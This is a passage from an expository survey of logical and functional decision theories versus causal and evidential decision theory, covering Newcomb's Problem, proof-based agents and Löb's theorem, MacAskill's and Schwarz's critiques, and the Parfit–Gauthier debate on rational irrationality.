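Schwarz also argues that an agent who supposes that FDT returns "take both boxes" breaks the rules of probability. The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that FDT returns "take one box". She is then certain of the premises but gives the conclusion a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by James Joyce, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will maximize expected utility. Schwarz objects that the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent when she supposes something.

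Suppose FDT returns one act for problem P and another for problem Q. When the agent imagines a different output for P, she also needs to know whether she may hold the output for Q fixed. If she may not, she might choose an act in P because of the advantages of some other act in Q.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. The agent also needs to work out only how other people's predictions of her would differ if her algorithm returned something else, which people do fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

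The comparison with mathematicians works while the agent doesn't know what she will decide. According to Arbital, some defenders of LDT hold that an algorithm has no reason to imagine a world it already knows to be impossible. But an FDT agent who understands Newcomb's Problem is almost certain that she will take one box, so she can't rely on ignorance to work out what would happen if she took both. Yudkowsky and Soares still have her consider that case, and they compare it to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false.

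### The $5 and the $10

An agent that relies on logical implication alone can go wrong even in a trivial choice. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and a description of the rules, and it chooses by searching for proofs about what it gets if it takes each bill.

Let S be the statement "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." Suppose the program first checks whether S has a proof. If so, it takes the $5, since S makes that look better. If not, it goes on to other statements. It then reaches the wrong choice as follows:

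1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The program gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also makes two proof-searching FairBots cooperate, the system can therefore prove S.

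The program finds the proof and takes the $5. It has proved nothing false. It could also prove that it gets $10 if it takes the $10, but it acts before looking for that proof. A program that searched in a different order might find that proof first.

An evidential reasoner can go wrong in a similar way. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, she can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then whenever she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has caused it. Taking the $100 is therefore a sign that she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1.

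Experience will not correct her, because on the rare occasions when she takes the $100, a ray has struck her and she does lose $900. Followers of CDT and FDT ignore the correlation and take the $100. The evidential reasoner can thus use conditional probability to reach an absurd conclusion about a choice she doesn't make, just as the program can derive one from logical implication.

### Searching from the best outcome down

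The program can avoid the mistake by searching in a better order. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available policies and looks for a proof that the outcome will occur if the agent's algorithm returns that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

In the choice between the bills, the agent starts with the $10 outcome. It stops when it finds a proof that if it takes the $10 bill, it gets $10. It could go wrong only if it first found a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to $10. It would then take the $5 bill and get $5, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is consistent, there is no such proof. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that an agent that uses this method to evaluate its own options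 reliably picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

The method also removes the need to draw a diagram with a node for every copy of the agent, because the proof itself has to identify the copies, wherever they are. In the case of the trading program and the researcher who holds a copy of its original code, the possible outcomes are 0, −100 and −150 million dollars. The agent first looks for a policy that leads to 0, and finds that refusing to pay does, because the researcher's copy would also refuse and he would never release the virus. If the policy were to pay, he would foresee the payment and release it.

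Simplified agents of this kind can play against each other on a real computer, because a fast algorithm can determine what they can prove about one another. Arbital reports that PrudentBot, the program that cooperates with FairBot but not with a stone, turned out to be a special case of proof-based decision theory.

The full method has serious limits. It requires knowing whether a proof exists, which no computer can determine in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. The method also considers only outcomes that certainly follow from a policy, so it can fail when chance plays a part. Replacing proofs with probabilities would require the probability of an outcome given an output that the algorithm never returns, which again means dividing by zero.

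The method can fail even without chance when it is applied to a different algorithm. Suppose "high", "medium" and "low" lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which would be best for a program that always returns "low". The system can prove that the program never returns "medium", so it can also prove that if the program did, the payoff would be 3. The method may therefore select "medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question makes sense for such a simple program, or for a rock with the word "low" written on it.

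Vladimir Slepnev devised a game in 2011 that shows a different weakness. A person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The agent therefore gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

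### Which processes run the same computation

Anyone using TDT's diagrams has to decide where to draw the arrows. Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT relies on treating different implementations of the same mathematical function as having the same result for logical rather than causal reasons. This assumes that there is a fact about which function a physical process implements.

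MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we choose to read it. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that gives the same answers, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second machine works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the physical processes alone do not settle which reading is correct.

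He applies this to the Predictor. The Predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm on one interpretation but not on another. If neither interpretation is more correct, FDT gives no definite advice about how many boxes to take.

A defender can reply that the two calculators don't need to run the same algorithm. Someone who hasn't multiplied 678 by 987 but sees 669186 on our calculator will expect −669186 on the foreign one. Each result determines the other, whatever the signs mean, and the arrows in the diagram need to represent this relation. In Newcomb's Problem, the Predictor also acts on his simulation. If he fills the box whenever the simulation shows a minus sign, we know what the sign means for the agent's payoff.

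This reply needs a limit on how we may translate one process into another. With a long enough codebook, someone could read the answer to any multiplication from the cracks in a rock. But she would have to do the multiplication first to write the codebook, so she would learn nothing from the rock. Translating the foreign calculator's output takes only the rule "reverse the sign", which she can state without knowing any answers. A defender can therefore explain why the rock doesn't count, but has no exact rule for how much of the computation a translation may do. Soares and Fallenstein raise the related practical problem that an agent may fail to recognize her own algorithm if someone has disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language.

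MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. In a series of Predictors, the first might simulate the agent in full, while each later one relies a little less on her reasoning and a little more on outward signs, such as where she comes from. Somewhere along the series, FDT would stop recommending that she take only one box.

The same is true of CDT in other cases. In the game where the Predictor sometimes waits to see what the agent does, CDT switches to recommending one box once the chance that he waits passes 0.001. The switch is harmless because the two acts are almost equally good near that point. A defender of FDT can say the same if dependence comes in degrees. But if a process either implements the agent's function or doesn't, the value of taking one box will jump from one Predictor to the next.

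### What an agent would have to find out

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate FDT's supposition about logic from its rule against updating. A mechanised graph pairs each ordinary variable with a *mechanism*, another variable that determines how the ordinary one responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's Problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the forecast, because the Predictor bases the forecast on how she decides.

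FDT's policy formula, E(V | do(D = π)), intervenes on this decision rule, and the intervention has two readings. Suppose two agents run the same source code. To intervene on one agent's rule could mean changing the physical program in her machine, which leaves the other's alone. It could also mean changing what that source code turns into wherever anyone runs it, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph of the second kind a logical-causal model. FDT uses this model, while an updateless form of CDT uses the same formula with the first reading. Combining three kinds of supposition with updating or not updating gives six theories:

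| Theory | Newcomb's Problem | Transparent version, large box full | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

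Updateless CDT takes one box because the graph includes the agent's rule as a physical cause of the forecast. In these three problems, FDT needs logical counterfactuals only to cooperate with the copy.

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities that each theory requires. An EDT agent can watch similar people face the problem and record what they do and what they get. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, run by an outsider whose interference the Predictor could not foresee. An updateless CDT agent needs one that assigns decision rules instead. For FDT, nobody can describe a suitable experiment, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the probabilities. An engineer can edit source code that two machines share and see both change, but this replaces one function with another.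 It doesn't show what would happen if the original function had a different output.

They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since an agent can learn what it requires by observation. As far as they can tell, it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking version of the chewing-gum problem. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. But Yudkowsky offered TDT as a principle on which people should both take one box and chew the gum, and updateless EDT may imply that they shouldn't chew it if their decision rules are correlated with the gene. Also, an agent who is certain of her own decision rule can't use conditional probability to evaluate any other.

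### Whether causal counterfactuals are better founded

Defenders of LDT answer that CDT's counterfactuals are a chosen convention too. Arbital points out that nobody can observe a world in which the agent acted differently. Pearl's rule, which changes the act and keeps the past as it was, is one way of imagining such a world, and changing the output of the computation is another. Anyone who calls the second way false because it disagrees with the first is assuming that the first is correct.

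Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about dominance. Taking both boxes dominates if we hold the forecast fixed and vary the act, but it makes the agent poorer if we instead hold fixed the fact that the forecast nearly always matches the act. Every rule for imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so the dominance argument can't help us choose between the rules.

CDT's diagrams are also incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein note that an act is the work of many transistors or neurons rather than a basic part of the world. They imagine a machine that may overheat if it thinks too hard, so that some choices are riskier to reach than others. A diagram that represents the choice as a single node omits this difference in risk.

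An agent can check one of her conditionals against the world, namely the one about the act she actually performs. CDT can get even this one wrong, as it did for the reasoner who bet on a full box. In Arbital's version, two-thirds of people take one box, the Predictor never errs, and a causal reasoner who hasn't yet worked out her own choice gives a full box a credence of 2/3. She calculates:

- Taking both boxes: 2/3 × 1,001,000 + 1/3 × 1,000 ≈ $667,667
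- Taking one box: 2/3 × 1,000,000 ≈ $666,667

She takes both and receives $1,000.

A causal theorist can answer that this reasoner should have foreseen her own choice and lowered her credence that the box was full to zero. She would then expect $1,000, and taking both boxes would still be $1,000 better than taking one. Arbital objects that a reasoner who keeps revising her credence may never stop, but this happens in cases like Death in Damascus, not in Newcomb's Problem. The objection is stronger in Death in Damascus, because a traveller who settles at the balance point still overestimates her chance of survival.

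The causal theorist can also deny that the two conventions are equally good, since she supposes only a different physical act. Schwarz adds that her answer is the natural one in English. If the opaque box is empty and someone asks what would happen if the agent took only that box, we would ordinarily say that she would get an empty box. He allows that with a very reliable Predictor the question can also be read so that the answer is that she would get the million. But how much money one-boxers make in the long run doesn't affect what the question means. He therefore advises defenders of FDT to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and to discuss only what would be true if FDT returned a certain output.

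Her best reply is that people can test causal claims by intervening, which gives them a reason to trust causal counterfactuals about acts that nobody performs. Logical counterfactuals don't yet have comparable support.

Arbital says that since all but one of the worlds an agent imagines are logically impossible, she is free to imagine them in whatever coherent way leaves her richest. The choice between the bills shows how much this argument depends on the words "leaves her richest". The program that takes the $5 correctly predicts that it will get $5. Its mistake is about the $10, which it never takes. A causal theorist can say that the program is wrong because picking up the other bill would have given it $10. A defender of LDT who relies on Arbital's argument has to say that a program that imagined the alternatives differently would have ended up with more money.

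## Why the reasonable answer should be the best policy

Gloria can often choose without a theory of logical counterfactuals. If a problem's description specifies what each decision-type receives, she picks the type with the highest average payoff. A causal theorist may agree that this makes her rich but still say that the reasonable choice, once the Predictor has gone, is to take both boxes. Defenders of TDT and its successors think it is a mistake to hold both views.

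### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky never numbers his premises, but the argument in his essay *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* and his later paper comes to this:

1. The purpose of deciding is to get the outcomes one wants.
2. In a decision-determined problem, an agent's outcomes depend on what she decides and on nothing else about her.
3. She may reach any decision by any reasoning.
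4. One decision is better than another if agents who make it can expect better outcomes than agents who make the other.
5. Therefore, a standard that calls the worse-paid decision "reasonable" measures loyalty to a method, not how well an agent decides.

The essay states the first premise as a slogan, that rational agents should "win". Winning means getting as much as possible of whatever one values, so an agent who values other people's happiness wins by making them happy. The standard is how well an agent can expect to do on average, so luck doesn't count. Yudkowsky points out that someone wins the lottery every week, and that buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

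In 2000 the philosopher Marion Ledwig complained that people keep arguing for one-boxing without offering a rational decision theory to support it. Yudkowsky agrees that it is better to have such a theory than not. But he replies that the goal in Newcomb's Problem is to leave with the most money, just as the goal of science is to find the truth, not to be scientific.

Under the third premise, a one-boxer can simply take the box whatever she believes, which answers the objection that she must believe something false about it. Yudkowsky calls a way of thinking that people follow for its own sake a "ritual of cognition". The Predictor responds only to her choice, so she can use any method of reasoning, and the only reason to prefer one method over another is the decisions it produces. Arbital adds that we can control our algorithm's output to the same degree that we can control our acts.

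Most causal theorists can accept the first three premises. They reject the fourth because it compares people who take one box with people who take both, and the two groups usually have different amounts of money in front of them. A causal theorist agrees that we decide for the sake of outcomes, but she means the outcomes an agent can bring about by acting now. By that measure, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one would, so she can call it reasonable without being loyal to any method.

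Some people reject the first premise instead. They think two-boxing is reasonable but predictably loses in this case. Yudkowsky compares this attitude to a Hollywood stereotype in which Captain Kirk predictably does better than the logical Spock. He treats causal theorists who believe that two-boxers are doing their best to win as a separate group. Answering them requires defending the comparison premise.

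Yudkowsky compares choices to beliefs. A belief can be reasonable but false if the evidence was misleading, but someone who is deciding what to believe shouldn't call one belief reasonable while thinking that another is more likely to be true. In the same way, a reasonable choice may turn out badly, but an agent should not expect it to do worse than another choice at the moment she makes it. A causal theorist can reply that she meets this standard, because she expects to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than she would have got by taking one.

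### How much Yudkowsky claims to have shown

The argument's weak conclusion is that some rule an agent can apply on the spot, such as Gloria's, gives her the best policy in every decision-determined problem she fully understands. Its strong conclusion is that following such a rule is what it means to be rational.

The weak conclusion already rules out an explanation that a causal theorist might have given, that one-boxers are rich because they prepared. Gloria takes one box with no warning or preparation. Yudkowsky adds that even if causal reasoners are rational and Gloria isn't, rational agents still wish they were like her, at least if they expect to meet such problems. A causal theorist can accept this without accepting the strong conclusion.

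At this point in his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky writes that, using only terms he has defined, he cannot say he has shown that CDT is irrational or that Gloria is more rational than a causal theorist. He can say that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones, and that a causal theorist who faces a decision-determined problem wishes he were Gloria. He leaves readers to judge, for now, what this implies about rationality. He is cautious partly because a claim of reflective inconsistency is easier to check than a claim of irrationality. The earlier essay also admits that its criticism of CDT is not conclusive.

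Yudkowsky argues that two sides who agree on what CDT recommends and on how a causal reasoner would rewrite herself still have something to argue about. They may take different boxes, and if lives were at stake they would try to change each other's minds. He therefore doesn't think the dispute over the word "rational" can be ended in the same way as the one over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls where nobody can hear it. In the tree's case, the question adds nothing once we have said that the air vibrates and nobody has an experience of hearing.

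Yudkowsky thinks a general theory could settle whether one-boxing is rational if its principles were appealing in their own right and it included CDT as a special case. One-boxing would then be rational for the same reason as any ordinary good choice. He offers TDT as such a theory. The strong conclusion therefore depends partly on whether TDT or one of its successors is a satisfactory general theory. None of them yet has a full account of logical counterfactuals.

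Yudkowsky also recommends first constructing an agent who reliably gets rich, and then asking whether her way of choosing makes sense as a whole. Philosophers usually start with their intuitions about what is reasonable and build a theory to fit them. A critic can object that Yudkowsky's approach already assumes that wealth is a sign of good choosing, so it cannot be used to defend the comparison premise.

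### Envying another person's choice

Joyce addresses the comparison premise through a dialogue between Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it. A psychologist plays the Predictor's part. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the money. She knew this about herself, so it was reasonable for her to think that the million was not there and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel wishes she were Irene's type, but according to Joyce she is wishing for Irene's options.

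Yudkowsky replies in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* that a rational agent never envies another person's mere choice, a general principle he says is part of how he defines rationality. The agent might envy someone's genes, because she can't have them, but she can make any choice she likes. He tells Rachel, "Just do the act you envy."

But if Rachel's box is empty, she would still get nothing by copying Irene's act. A defender of Yudkowsky's advice can answer that her type is just the kind of choice she makes. If she takes one box, she is Irene's type, and the Predictor most likely foresaw it. Arbital says that Rachel's algorithm is deciding right then what type of agent to be, and that she takes both boxes only because she believes she can't control her type. When Rachel says she knows she is the type who takes the money, she is using the conclusion of her deliberation as a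 premise.

Joyce's argument survives this criticism, because Rachel does not need to know her type. By the causal calculation, she gains $1,000 from taking both boxes, however likely she thinks it is that the opaque box is full. She envies Irene's better chance of a full box, but on Joyce's view she can't obtain that chance by choosing now. The principle about envy therefore supports one-boxing only if an agent settles her type when she chooses.

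Yudkowsky warns against explaining away the one-boxers' wealth as an unfair advantage. He compares this to saying that people who choose not to jump off a cliff do better only because they have the advantage of not jumping. A causal theorist will answer that the comparison fails, since jumping causes the fall but taking both boxes doesn't empty either of them.

### Whose riches to compare

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. He says that each side finds a different conditional convincing. One-boxers think, "If I take one box I will be a millionaire," while two-boxers think, "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand." An agent can accept both. The two conditionals differ in the same way as the two sentences about Oswald and Kennedy, so Lewis and his opponents can agree about who ends up rich and still disagree about what to do.

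In Lewis's view, one-boxers really do win, because the set-up rewards them in advance for being disposed to make an irrational choice. A comment on Arbital corrects the claim in the site's introduction that Lewis thinks they only seem to win.

Lewis called the dispute a standoff because followers of EDT can consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly enrich people for violating EDT's standard. He rejected an argument that would have helped his side. Suppose a predictor promises a million to anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. Someone suggested that a follower of EDT could reason, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for me, so the rational thing is to take both boxes." Taking one box would then be irrational by EDT's standard but would still pay a million. Lewis objected that a person who is still deliberating can't already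 be sure that she will do the rational thing. If she were sure, she would have no decision left to assess by EDT's standard.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* gives the causal theorist a way to keep a link between rationality and money. In it, a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue after playing Newcomb's Problem with a 90% accurate Predictor. The one-boxer says that a choice is rational if nobody else facing the same choice could expect to make more money by repeating it many times. Over a long run, the average almost certainly comes close to the expected value, so this test removes the effect of luck.

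The two-boxer objects that they would not be playing the same long run, since the opaque box would be full much more often for the one-boxer. These are the average winnings per game:

| | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Long run of a one-boxer, with 90% of boxes full | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Long run of a two-boxer, with 10% of boxes full | $100,000 | $101,000 |

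The one-boxer compares her $900,000 with the two-boxer's $101,000. The two-boxer uses Wells's standard of equal opportunity and compares figures from the same row. She gets as much as she can from her own long run of games, while the one-boxer gives up $1,000 in every game.

Under the one-boxer's test, people "face the same choice" only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She uses this requirement to explain why she need not admire Fred, a third player who saw a full transparent box and left the thousand beside it. Fred got rich, but he had different evidence from someone who sees an empty box or an opaque one. This explanation suits a follower of EDT, who would take both transparent boxes, but a follower of FDT doesn't need it because she would do as Fred did.

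In a game with two doors, the first version of the two-boxer's test counts both choices as irrational. The Predictor, who is 80% accurate, puts $100 behind the door he expects her not to choose. If she always chooses the black door, she averages $20, but she would have averaged $80 by choosing white over the same series of games. The same reasoning applies if she always chooses white.

The two-boxer then evaluates strategies that choose each door with some probability. If she chooses each door half the time, the money is behind each door half the time, and she calculates that no other strategy would average more than $50. The one-boxer points out that the two-boxer will average only $20, because the Predictor can foresee which door she picks each time. The two-boxer eventually concludes that an agent's rationality shows in how much wealth she *creates* over the long run, not in how much she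 has at the end. Gallow thus shows how a causal theorist can reject the comparison premise and still hold that rational choice has something to do with getting rich.

### Hoping to find a reason

Yudkowsky asks causal theorists whether they would want to look very hard for an argument that taking one box is rational. If they found one, they would take only that box and expect to find it full. He also asks whether they would spend an extra hour thinking if they were confident it would convince them. He finds this position odd because we normally think to find out which choice is best, not to find a reason to believe that a particular choice is best.

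A causal theorist can reply that the effect of the hour depends on whether the Predictor has already examined her. If he hasn't, convincing herself may cause him to fill the box, so she has an ordinary reason to try. If he has, convincing herself will only cause her to leave $1,000 behind. She would be glad to learn that she would be convinced, since this would suggest that the box was full, but she regards acting on that hope as managing the news. Her position is uncomfortable because the good news concerns her own future reasoning, but it is consistent.

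Raising the stakes makes the discomfort worse. In a second version of Yudkowsky’s black-hole case, the visible box holds a device with a 5% chance of saving Earth, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. If the Predictor is 90% accurate and the two devices work independently, the chances that Earth survives are:

- Taking only the opaque box: 0.9 × 99% = 89.1%
- Taking both boxes: 0.1 × 99.05% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 14.4%

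Yudkowsky asks whether someone who defends two-boxing when money is at stake would be tempted to do something "irrational" here. If so, he suggests, the rational decision may be the one she makes when she cares more about the stakes than about being rational.

The causal theorist can say that high stakes support her answer too. If the opaque box is empty, the visible device is Earth's only chance, and a one-boxer gives it up. The example will persuade people who think they should compare 89.1% with 14.4%. Someone who takes the contents as settled compares 0% with 5% if the box is empty, or 99% with 99.05% if it is full, and both comparisons favor taking the visible device as well.

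### When a bad rule feels reasonable

Yudkowsky uses the example of Abby to show that an agent's sense of what is reasonable can be wrong. Whenever Abby has exactly four options, she picks the first in alphabetical order. She has turned this habit into a principle, "alphabetical dominance", which correctly describes which choices feel sensible to her. She may come to see that an agent who takes a 90% chance of $10,000 does better, and still say that this does not make the choice rational, just as two-boxers say about one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

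Yudkowsky imagines giving Abby four more options: instantly destroy the human species, receive $100, receive $1,000, or solve all of humanity's major problems. "Instantly" comes first alphabetically, so Abby might reluctantly say that destroying humanity is the rational act, but that she is strongly tempted to do something irrational. We would advise her to give in and to change her mind about what is rational.

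Yudkowsky uses Abby to criticize a common way of arguing in decision theory. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave a visible thousand dollars beside a visible million, and concluded that any argument for doing so was flawed. Yudkowsky answers that we can never change theories if we reject a new one whenever its advice looks absurd by the standards of our current one. Physics students, for example, learn that space is curved even though the human brain pictures it as flat.

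A critic can reply that experiments forced physicists to accept curved space, whereas the two sides here already agree about who gets rich and still disagree about what is rational. Yudkowsky also has to appeal to his own intuitions, which he accepts because he says people can only criticize one intuition by using others. Abby argues against alphabetical dominance from the principle that extra options should not harm an agent who chooses wisely, and Yudkowsky thinks a causal reasoner should use the same principle against two-boxing. But causal theorists have a reason to doubt it when other people are predicting us. In McClennen's game, Column does better if he can't play Right, because Row then trusts him, and a causal theorist doesn't think this makes Column foolish.

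In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds that standard decision theories do not depend only on intuitions about cases. Philosophers have also derived the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic conditions on what a rational person may prefer. Alphabetical dominance has no such support. Schwarz would like followers of FDT to say which of the conditions behind CDT they reject. So although Abby's example shows that a rule can feel reasonable and be bad, it doesn't show that CDT is such a rule.

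### One theory of choice or two

According to Arbital, a causal decision theorist has to study both rational decisions and the complicated, "irrational" algorithm that a rational agent would want her future self to run. A defender of LDT has only one subject to study, because the same principle describes how an agent wants to choose now and how she wants to choose later. Arbital adds that people are so used to "useful irrationality" that even the claim that rational agents should want to be rational sounds odd.

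The Ultimatum Game is an example. One player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A causal reasoner would accept an offer of $1, since $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer her only $1. If he knew that she would refuse anything below $9, and he too was a causal reasoner, he would offer $9. So CDT recommends accepting $1 once the offer has been made, but it also recommends becoming a person who would refuse it, if she can do so before he decides what to offer.

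A causal reasoner who rewrites herself would build a successor that responds to predictions made after the date of the rewrite but not to earlier ones. Arbital compares this to a theory of belief that tells us to weigh the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, where we should believe whatever he says. We would distrust that exception, and Arbital argues that we should distrust the successor's cutoff date too.

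A causal theorist can reply that she has one theory rather than two. She should choose the act with the best effects, whether she is accepting an offer or changing her character. These acts have different effects, so she gets different answers. The date matters only because it determines which predictions she could still influence. CDT is also simple to state, even though the character people should sometimes acquire under it is complicated.

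Arbital concedes that simplicity and self-approval aren't enough. A map showing only an equilateral triangle is very simple, but it isn't the best map of a city. These virtues count in favor of LDT only if its followers don't need false beliefs and don't end up poorer. According to Arbital, both conditions hold.

LDT does not yet have a settled answer for bargaining, though. Each of two LDT players would like to seem as immovable as a stone with a demand written on it, and if both succeed, they get nothing. One suggestion is that a player who considers $5 out of $10 a fair share should accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01. She would then accept $4 about 83% of the time, and the proposer would average just under $5, so he would gain nothing by offering less than half. Nobody has derived this rule from first principles or shown what counts as fair.

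### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if the acts it leads to are irrational. He describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out. Parfit says that it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, he says that it would be better for the motorist in the desert to be trustworthy, but that this doesn't show that paying the driver would be rational.

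Parfit can accept that we decide for the sake of outcomes, but he rejects the comparison premise. He thinks the benefits of having a disposition count in favor of acquiring it, not in favor of each act that comes from it.

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate with others who share this disposition, even when cheating would benefit them. He held that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. On this view, if it is rational for a motorist to become trustworthy, it is also rational for the motorist to pay. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT closely resembles both Gauthier's proposal and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory".

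Parfit objected with cases about threats. Suppose a woman does best by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, because other people then stop threatening her. One day a man who has forgotten this about her threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, she is rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks this is plainly false. In his view, she was rational to acquire the disposition, but it has now led her to act irrationally.

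Gauthier narrowed his view in a 1994 article, proposing that an agent should carry out a plan only while she can still expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. The motorist passes this test, since losing $100 is better than dying in the desert. The woman with the coconut fails it, so she should hand the coconut over. But anyone who predicts her well can now foresee that she will give in, so her policy no longer protects her. The rule also differs from UDT in counterfactual mugging. An agent who has lost the toss would have been $100 better off without the plan to pay, so by this test she should refuse.

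A comparison with belief supports Parfit. Taking money to believe that the sky is green might be rational, but the belief would still be unreasonable. Defenders of the strong conclusion answer that beliefs have their own standard, truth, while a decision has no purpose apart from the outcomes it leads to. The dispute is then again about the difference between the outcomes that an act brings about and the outcomes that come with being a person who would do it.

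### Judging an act by the situation it is made in

Schwarz begins *On Functional Decision Theory* by observing that decision theorists have long accepted that people would sometimes be better off if they were irrational, and he sees no reason to give this up. He thinks that how a person came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do in it. If she is already facing a threat, not being threatened isn't one of her options, and learning that people of another type seldom receive threats doesn't help her. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgment from premises the other side accepts.

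Schwarz objects to the comparison premise because success can be measured in more than one way. If we compare agents in the same situation, such as people who can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. If we also count which situations agents find themselves in, followers of FDT often do better. Schwarz says an engineer would use this second measure to choose which decision rule to build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. He thinks the engineer's question makes sense, but he doesn't accept that its answer determines what an agent should do in front of the boxes.

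Even an engineer designing an agent might not choose FDT. Schwarz would build one who follows CDT and cares about other people. Suppose two copies each face one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. A copy who cares only about her own sentence does better to confess, whatever the other does. A copy who cares equally about both sentences compares totals. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore the dominant act, and CDT recommends it.

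Yudkowsky would probably not accept this as a substitute. His essay considers an argument that people must limit how much they value very long lives to avoid certain losing bets. He replies that they should keep their values and give up the method that loses. A selfish agent who becomes unselfish to cooperate has changed what counts as winning. But Schwarz is discussing how to design an agent, or how evolution might have shaped one, not telling an existing agent to change what she wants. He accepts that his caring agent would still take both of the Predictor's boxes, but thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

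A reader of Schwarz's article objected that followers of FDT lose only in situations they seldom or never meet, because if a predictor is reliable, they will rarely face a threat that leaves them worse off for refusing. Schwarz replied in 2019 that purely selfish followers of FDT often get better results on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better on that test, though he can't prove it is the right one.

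Schwarz's test includes both two-boxers who find a full box and those who find an empty one, even though a 90% accurate Predictor makes the empty box nine times as common for them. Yudkowsky's averages weight each case by how often it occurs. An agent who does not yet know which situations she will meet has a clear reason to care how common they are. Schwarz thinks that once she is in one of them, its rarity no longer matters, while a defender of FDT thinks she should still do what she would have chosen before she knew.

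## Cases where the best policy demands a visible loss

An agent who follows the best policy may see at some point that it will bring her a loss and no benefit. If the loss is a hundred or a thousand dollars, a defender can say that habit explains our reluctance to accept it. Critics of functional decision theory (FDT) have therefore described cases in which the loss is death, ruin or misery.

### A bomb in the left box

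In MacAskill's case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box holds a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead Predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The Predictor's rule was to put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise to put nothing in it. The Predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, the Predictor explains that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

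Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing *L* dollars. The error rate is 10⁻²⁴, so the expected losses are:

- Always taking the left box: 10⁻²⁴ × *L*
- Always taking the right box: $100

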